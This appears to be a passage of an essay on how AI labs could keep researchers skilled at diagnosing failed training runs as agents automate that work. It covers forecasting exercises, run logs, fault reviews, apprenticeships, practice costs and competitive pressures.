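*Forecasting Social Science* analyses 53,298 forecasts about 100 research projects. The average forecast predicted the actual effects quite well, but forecasters tended to overestimate them. AI researchers may likewise expect too much from the changes they test, and a written record of their predictions would let them check. The study doesn't show that scoring predictions improves judgement, so the case for doing it rests on the general value of practice with feedback.

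An archive full of runs that agents stopped early would be a poor source of cases, because nobody knows how those runs would have ended. A lab could fix this by letting a random sample of them finish. If its agents stop 100 runs at the 20% mark, finishing five of them takes as much computing as four full runs. The lab would also learn how often its agents stop a run that would have done well.

### What written records preserve

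Replays and forecasts both need a good archive of past runs. Zhao and colleagues found that every forecaster they tested did worse with sparse logs. They advise labs to log densely and to store each run with its configuration, its code and a record of which earlier run it continued from. According to Google, Marin's system records the settings, code versions, datasets, measurements and output files for every step of its pipeline. Dense logs take up little space. A run of a million steps, with 100 four-byte measurements at each step, produces about 400 megabytes.

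Such a log doesn't record why anyone ran the experiment. Marin's public pages partly fill this gap. Its *Selected Experiment Reports* lists many experiments, with links to the curves and sometimes a one-line conclusion. One conclusion is that a penalty called z-loss can control exploding logits late in training. A newcomer who read only that line would know the rule without having seen the curve that led to it.

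A fault review preserves more. Marin's retrospective on its 32-billion-parameter model describes what the team saw in each phase, what it tried and what it learned, including the repairs that didn't work. Other labs could write the same kind of review after every serious fault. Each review should give the first visible sign, the explanations the team rejected, and the measurement that would have revealed the problem sooner. If six people meet for an hour and one of them spends half a day writing, a review takes ten hours of staff time.

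Daily logbooks are less certain to teach anything, because operators can copy down readings without taking them in, as Bainbridge observed. A logbook might work better if researchers had to record a judgement, such as what they expect the loss to be the next morning.

Researchers have begun to write their experience down for agents as well. *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a package of instructions and ready-made tools for post-training small language models. The package included habits that experienced people had learned, such as doing a small trial before a full run and not switching to different training software when something breaks. After each test, the agent had to read 15 randomly chosen outputs from the model and decide whether the main faults came from the data, the training or the prompts.

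The package raised the average benchmark score of agents running GPT-5.4 in Codex from 23.2 to 26.9, and of agents running DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 12.1 to 19.6. However, for one of the four models it had to improve, GPT-5.4 did slightly worse with the package than without it.

The package also made agents log the reason for each experiment, the starting checkpoint, the data, the settings, the result and the next step. On one of the four models, GPT-5.4 scored 32.6 with the full package, 26.7 with no package, and 24.1 with the package but without its logging and planning parts. Without those parts, the share of its evaluation commands that failed rose from 7.6% to 19.6%, apparently because it lost track of details such as which version of the model to test.

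Yu and colleagues tested agents, not people, so their results can't show whether a lab's staff would retain the written knowledge. They do show that some of what experienced researchers know can be put into words. A lab that writes this knowledge down won't lose it when somebody leaves. But once agents apply it, the staff have less reason to learn it and fewer chances to use it.

Written instructions were not enough for Collins's laser builders. Someone who reads that agents shouldn't switch training software doesn't learn how to recognise when the software itself is at fault. The people who write today's rules learned them through practice, and a new architecture will need new ones. A lab could preserve more of the knowledge by storing each rule with the failed run that led to it. A newcomer could then replay the run and try to work out the rule before reading it.

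### Agents that leave people some of the thinking

Agents could give researchers practice during ordinary work, most easily by explaining what they did. Developers who asked for explanations learned more about a new library than those who only delegated, but unrequested explanations may have less effect. In the farming trial, most experts repeated the agent's arguments as their own reasons, so a good explanation can also make people defer more to the agent.

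Bainbridge thought that people who follow a computer's advice get no practice in being "intelligent". She also argued that if a person has to check a computer's decisions, the computer must use methods and work at a pace that the person can follow, even if this is less efficient. A tuning agent could, for instance, change one setting at a time and state the result it predicts, though this would take extra runs.

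Asking researchers for their own diagnosis first seems more promising. When a run fails, the agent would show the researcher the curves and logs, ask for a likely cause and a next check, and only then give its own diagnosis. The researcher would have to take a position first, which participants in the farming trial did in only a minority of decisions. The best evidence for this approach is that GPT Tutor largely avoided harming learning in Bastani and colleagues' experiment. But the students were learning mathematics, and the experiment can't show that attempting problems first protected them.

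The question shouldn't delay an urgent repair, since the agent can restart the run at once and use the saved logs to ask about the fault later. The agent also shouldn't ask about everything. Bainbridge describes a study in which computer assistance made performance worse, because operators still made the decisions and had to check the computer as well. Five questions a week, at three minutes each, would take each person about 12 hours a year.

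A lab could also leave some diagnoses entirely to people, with the agent running only the tests they request. This option is the closest to the old way of learning, but it takes the most time. If each problem took two to three days, as Anthropic's debugging-flag problem normally would have, one a month would take a team 24 to 36 working days a year.

Individual researchers can work on maintaining the skill without waiting for their lab. In *Agentic Skill Decay*, the software engineer Osmani (2026) advises new programmers to form a hypothesis before prompting an agent, predict what might fail and sometimes solve the problem by hand. Osmani, who has talked to several AI labs, says their products mostly aim to deliver a result quickly and teach only users who ask to be taught. This is one practitioner's opinion, but it suggests that the products' default settings won't preserve the skill.

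Marin lets contributors use coding agents, but they must be able to explain why the change matters. The rule is easy to apply and helps a little, though Marin introduced it to spare its reviewers from throwaway submissions. It tests whether people understand the change rather than whether they could predict its effect on a run.

### Who should get the practice

Labs also have to decide who deals with the faults that agents can't resolve. In an on-call rotation, everyone takes a turn at being responsible for the live runs. This spreads the experience widely but thinly. Suppose that a lab has 12 hard faults a year and 20 researchers who share the rotation equally. Each will handle 0.6 faults a year on average. If faults arrive at random, the chance that a given person sees none all year is

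$$e^{-0.6} \approx 0.55$$

If a group of four specialists handles the faults instead, each sees three a year on average, and the chance that a given specialist sees none in a year is $e^{-3}$, or about 5%. As agents get better, hard faults will become rarer and people will learn even less from the rotation. Bainbridge expected this, and thought that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training their operators.

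Meta already had a few such specialists in debugging stalled jobs before agents took over much of that work. A lab that relies on specialists can lose the skill if one or two people leave, and somebody else has to suspect a silent failure before a specialist can help.

An apprenticeship addresses the first weakness. A junior researcher joins a specialist on every hard fault and proposes a diagnosis before hearing the specialist's. At eight hours per fault, this takes 96 hours a year per apprentice. Collins's interviews with laser builders support this approach, although personal contact often wasn't enough at first and he studied only a few laboratories.

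To address the second weakness, everyone else needs only enough intuition to know when to call a specialist. The forecasting exercise could maintain that intuition in less than 20 hours a year per person, while the specialists do the longer hands-on sessions and replays. If only four of the 20 researchers spend 5% of their time tuning by hand, the share of the group's time spent on it falls to 1%. This seems the best compromise for a large lab, although nobody has compared it with the alternatives.

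### Which practices have the best evidence?

The table ranks the practices by how strong the evidence is that they maintain or build human skill. The costs are rough estimates for a team of ten.

| Practice | Best evidence | Cost per year | Known use in AI labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-on tuning on a schedule | Experiments with refresher sessions in simulated plants | 1,000 hours | None found |
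| Agents that ask for a prediction first | A randomised experiment with students | 120 hours | None found |
| Replays of failed runs | The refresher experiments, but mixed results from pilots | 220 hours | None found |
| Apprenticeship with a specialist | Interviews with laser builders | 96 hours per apprentice | Informal specialists at Meta |
| Scored forecasts | General value of feedback; no test of this exercise | 230 hours | Unscored predictions at Marin |
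| Shared records and fault reviews | Good evidence that they help agents, little that they keep people skilled | 10 hours per review | Marin; Meta's OPT-175B logbook |

The order of the top two depends on whose skill the lab wants to maintain. The refresher experiments tested whether people retained something they had already learned, so they are more relevant to veterans, while the experiment with students is more relevant to newcomers. Records rank last only because the ranking concerns people's skill. They take little effort to keep, and the replays and forecasts depend on them.

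### Would a competing lab pay for this?

A lab that spends 5% of its researchers' time on practice might fall behind one that spends nothing. But practice costs little compared with a large run. A run that used 10,000 processors for 30 days at \$2 per processor-hour would cost \$14.4 million, or \$20,000 an hour. At the \$150 an hour that METR used for skilled work, a year of the forecasting exercise for ten people costs about \$34,000, which is less than two hours of the run. A year of hands-on practice costs about \$156,000, or eight hours of the run. If the researchers' time were worth ten times as much, hands-on practice would cost a little over three days of the run, whereas the *SIGMA* team lost 15 days of training to a single fault.

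Practice would therefore be worth the money if it occasionally let someone catch a fault days before the agents did. Nobody has shown that practice does this, so the lab spends money now on a benefit that may never come. Competitors also get part of any benefit when trained people leave to work for them. A lab may stop the practice to save money, as the organisation in Gan and Gan's model did.

Competition is more likely to favour practices that bring immediate benefits, and those do the least for human skill. Dense records improve agents immediately. Good forecasts save computing, but a model can make them. Zhao and colleagues replayed ten groups of pretraining runs from two projects and let GPT-5.6 Sol choose one run per group to continue after the first 20%. The chosen runs ended very close to the best available loss. The model's choices took 34% less computing in one project and 43% less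 in the other than reaching that result by continuing whichever runs were ahead. A lab can get these savings even if none of its researchers could have made the choices.

Airlines compete too, and regulators have partly addressed this by requiring some practice. The FAA added several manual exercises to the required training at US airlines, including flying by hand without reliable airspeed readings. For ordinary flights it only encourages manual flying, and EASA has decided that the concern doesn't justify a binding directive. A similar minimum for AI labs could require someone who has recently passed a fault-detection test to approve each large run. Since every lab would have to comply, none would fall behind the others by doing so. But first someone would have to show that people who do well on such a test also catch more faults in real runs.
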